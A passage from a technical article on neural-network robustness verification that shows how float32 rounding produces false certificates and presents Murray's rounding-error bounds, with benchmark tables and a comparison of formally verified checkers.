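The result changed when Murray altered the digit classifier's biases, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. Biases don't affect Lipschitz constants, and in exact arithmetic the two changes cancel, apart from a small effect on which neurons are active. In float32, the two changes don't cancel cleanly. Numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so an activation of 0.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125. Summing these large values in the output layer adds further rounding errors in proportion to their size.

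The altered digit classifier still had an accuracy of 98.33%, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of its 10,000 test images. The search found false certificates for all three altered networks:

| Network | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 370 | 7.9% |

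These numbers are lower bounds, because the search can miss failures. Murray checked every pair in exact arithmetic.

Exact logit verification has the same weakness, because very large intermediate values that cancel cause no error in exact arithmetic. For an ordinary trained network with clear margins, an exact result is probably a good guide to the deployed network's decision. It is a much poorer guide if an untrusted party supplied the weights.

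### Bounding the rounding error

To make the exact result apply to the deployed network, a verifier can calculate the largest possible rounding error and check that the margin exceeds it. Murray's method starts from the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, in which each operation has a relative error of at most u. For float32, u is 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8. If we leave out underflow for now, a computed sum of n products differs from the exact sum by at most

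γ_n · (sum of the absolute values of the products)

γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1

For n = 768 in float32, γ_n is about 4.6 × 10^−5. The bound holds for every order of addition, so it avoids the difficulty that Szász and colleagues found with intervals. Their example adds 512 ones, 2^24 and −2^24. The absolute values of these 514 terms total about 2^25, so the error bound is about 1,028. This covers the error of 512 that occurs when the computed result is 0 instead of 512.

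The next step is to carry the errors from layer to layer. At a single input, let h_j be the exact activations that enter a layer, and let e_j be bounds on their errors. The error in pre-activation i is then at most

sum over j of |w_ij| · e_j + γ_(n+1) · (sum over j of |w_ij| · (|h_j| + e_j)) + u · |b_i|

The first term carries the earlier errors forward. The second covers rounding in the sum of products and in adding the bias, which increases n by 1. The third covers the bias's share of the rounding in that addition. Murray proves a similar rule that tracks the lengths of whole vectors instead of individual entries, because the proof has to cover a region of inputs.

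Murray's theorem assumes that activation functions don't round, so it covers ReLU but not LeakyReLU. Murray expects that an activation that rounds would add one more term to the bound. For LeakyReLU, the derivation is short. If the computed pre-activation is negative, the activation's error is at most the error in z plus

u · α · (|z| + error in z)

Underflow can add another 2^−150 in float32. With a power-of-two slope, the u term disappears and only the allowance for underflow remains.

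For the example network in float32, with the stored slope and bias, the bounds are:

| Quantity | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| a1 | 1.5u |
| a2 | 0.175u |
| a3 | 2u |
| Logit A | 10.75u |
| Logit B | 5.15u |

The bound for a2 is small because the sign of z2 is certain, so the slope also shrinks the error from z2. Together, the errors in the two logits can change the margin by at most 15.9u, or about 9.5 × 10^−7. The margin is about 0.075, so A has the larger logit in float32 whatever the order of additions. The actual rounding error in the left-to-right calculation was about a hundredth of the bound.

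The bound also requires that no result overflows, or exceeds the largest number the format can store. Murray's certifier checks this before it bounds the errors in each layer. If the software replaces very small results with zero, the bound needs a larger allowance for underflow, but this allowance is still negligible in float32. Murray's theory doesn't cover hardware that multiplies at lower precision than the declared format or otherwise departs from the standard rules.

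Somani doesn't report such a bound, but the quote circuit has only one LeakyReLU layer, and the exported weights provide almost everything needed to calculate the bound. If it were smaller than every margin, it would prove the agreement with PyTorch that he measured, for all 1,280 prompts and on any hardware that follows the standard rules.

### What the bound costs

For a region of inputs, Murray's condition is

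computed margin − L · ε − (E_centre + E_region) > 0

E_centre bounds the error in the margin computed at the original input, and E_region bounds the error at any other input in the region. The Lipschitz constant describes only the exact network, so the argument uses E_centre to get from the computed margin to the exact one at the original input, the Lipschitz constant to bound the exact margin across the region, and E_region to get back to a computed margin. A verifier that already has the exact margin at the original input does not need E_centre.

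The extra terms make the condition harder to meet. Murray measured the share of test inputs certified with and without them, for float32 networks:

| Network | Rounding ignored | Worst-case bound | Bound tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS-1024 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
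| EMNIST-ByClass | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

HIGGS is a particle-physics task, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters. The last column uses an additional run in double precision. Murray measures how far the float32 activations are from the double-precision ones at the original input, then adds a proven bound on the double-precision run's error. The double-precision run also gives tighter limits on how large the activations can become across the region.

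Only CIFAR-10 lost more than 6.2 percentage points under the worst-case bound. The EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers but lost only 1.16 points, so network size doesn't explain the difference. The rounding allowance grows with the size of the input, while L · ε grows with the size of the disturbance. CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as long as the permitted disturbance, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. On average, the rounding allowance was slightly larger than L · ε for CIFAR-10, but only 8% of L · ε for EMNIST-ByClass.

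The new condition certified the same inputs as the old one in double precision, but none in half precision. The new certifier rejected all the false certificates from the earlier searches and certified nothing for the altered networks at the standard disturbance sizes.

Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, a verifier that uses linear bounds and also accounts for rounding in the running network. GPUPoly's own float32 setting verified almost nothing on four of five networks. Murray therefore modified it to run its analysis in double precision while allowing for float32 errors in each product. This version understates the errors in additions, so the comparison favours GPUPoly. The table gives the share of each tool's correct and certified answers that remained once it accounted for float32 rounding:

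| Network | Murray's method, with measurement | Modified GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 99.4% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 99.5% | 70.0% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 98.3% | 1.3% |

GPUPoly adds an allowance for every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the network's depth and width. Murray adds one allowance to the margin, and this allowance grows from layer to layer with the spectral norms. Murray's certifier was faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, while GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. However, all of the networks tested were specially trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, so ordinary networks might lose more certificates.

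The percentages don't apply to exact checks of listed prompts. At a single input, ε is 0, and the verifier fails to certify a decision only if the decision's exact margin is smaller than the rounding bound.

### Verifying the program that runs

A more direct approach is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on neural network code written in C. Their benchmark has 912 tasks with known correct answers, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

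On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer on 11% of tasks and a wrong answer on 3%, so roughly one definite answer in five was wrong. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Some tasks use C's mathematical library for functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. The verifiers don't fully support these functions, but supplying explicit code for them barely helped. The tools have improved since an earlier version of the benchmark came out in 2023, but they are still far from verifying a circuit as large as the one Somani used.

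If the deployment is deterministic, meaning that it always performs the same operations in the same order, running it once on each of the 1,280 prompts is a much easier way to establish what it does on that fixed list. The result applies only to that combination of hardware, software and batch size, whereas an exact margin with a rounding bound covers any present or future deployment that follows the standard rules.

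### Trusting the checker

Even a sound method can give a wrong result if its code has a bug. Somani's eight-prompt comparison with the monolithic encoding makes a mistake in folding or contraction unlikely, but it can't reveal a mistake that both methods share, such as a wrong slope in the exported file. The comparison with PyTorch could reveal one, because PyTorch computes the logits from the original model. Somani also published the results for each prompt, so others can recompute them with their own code.

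*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes two bugs that made an earlier certifier approve outputs that were not robust. The first appeared when Tobler's team repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next. This barely changes the true Lipschitz constants, but the certifier eventually computed values that were far too small. It reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust to disturbances of size 1.58, but the team found successful attacks of that size on 8,682 of the 10,000 images. The second bug made the certifier approve any output whose logits were all equal, even though the smallest disturbance can then change the decision.

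A formal proof of the checker's code rules out such bugs. The systems differ in what they prove:

| System | What the proof covers | What remains outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Tobler's team, in Dafny | the code of a robustness certifier that uses fractions | rounding in the running network |
| Desmartin and colleagues, in Imandra | the code that checks Marabou's proofs for ReLU networks | rounding in the running network |
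| Murray, in Rocq | the mathematics of the rounding bounds | the Python program that computes them |

Murray found false certificates issued by the certifier written in Dafny. The certifier's proof is correct, but it applies to a network that runs in exact arithmetic rather than floating point, so checking the code, however thoroughly, would not have prevented them.

Desmartin and colleagues chose to verify a proof checker because Marabou is too large and complex to verify directly. Imandra can run a program and prove theorems about the same code, which avoids the risk that the program differs from its mathematical description. They expect their checker could be extended to any piecewise-linear activation, which would include LeakyReLU. Murray tested the unverified Python program by confirming that its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the results of the Dafny certifier on three image classifiers.

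*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, where the same network can run on exact real numbers, intervals or a bit-by-bit model of float32. The paper proves that the basic operations of this float32 model agree with exact arithmetic followed by rounding, as long as no result is infinite or undefined. Outside programs can search for a proof, but Lean checks it before accepting the result. The paper still assumes the behavior of the code that runs on graphics processors, because Lean has no access to the order in which that code adds numbers.

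The bit-by-bit model is slow. In one step of an experiment on neural controllers, PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds and the Lean version about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. But checking a finished proof can be fast. For a small linear digit classifier, Lean took an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image to check robustness, and it certified 318 of 360 images.

A checker for sign certificates only needs to add, multiply and compare fractions, so it should be much easier to verify than any of these systems. Somani argues in prose that folding is sound and has not published a machine-checked proof. Even with such a proof, someone would still have to confirm that the exported file contains the right weights, slope and prompts.
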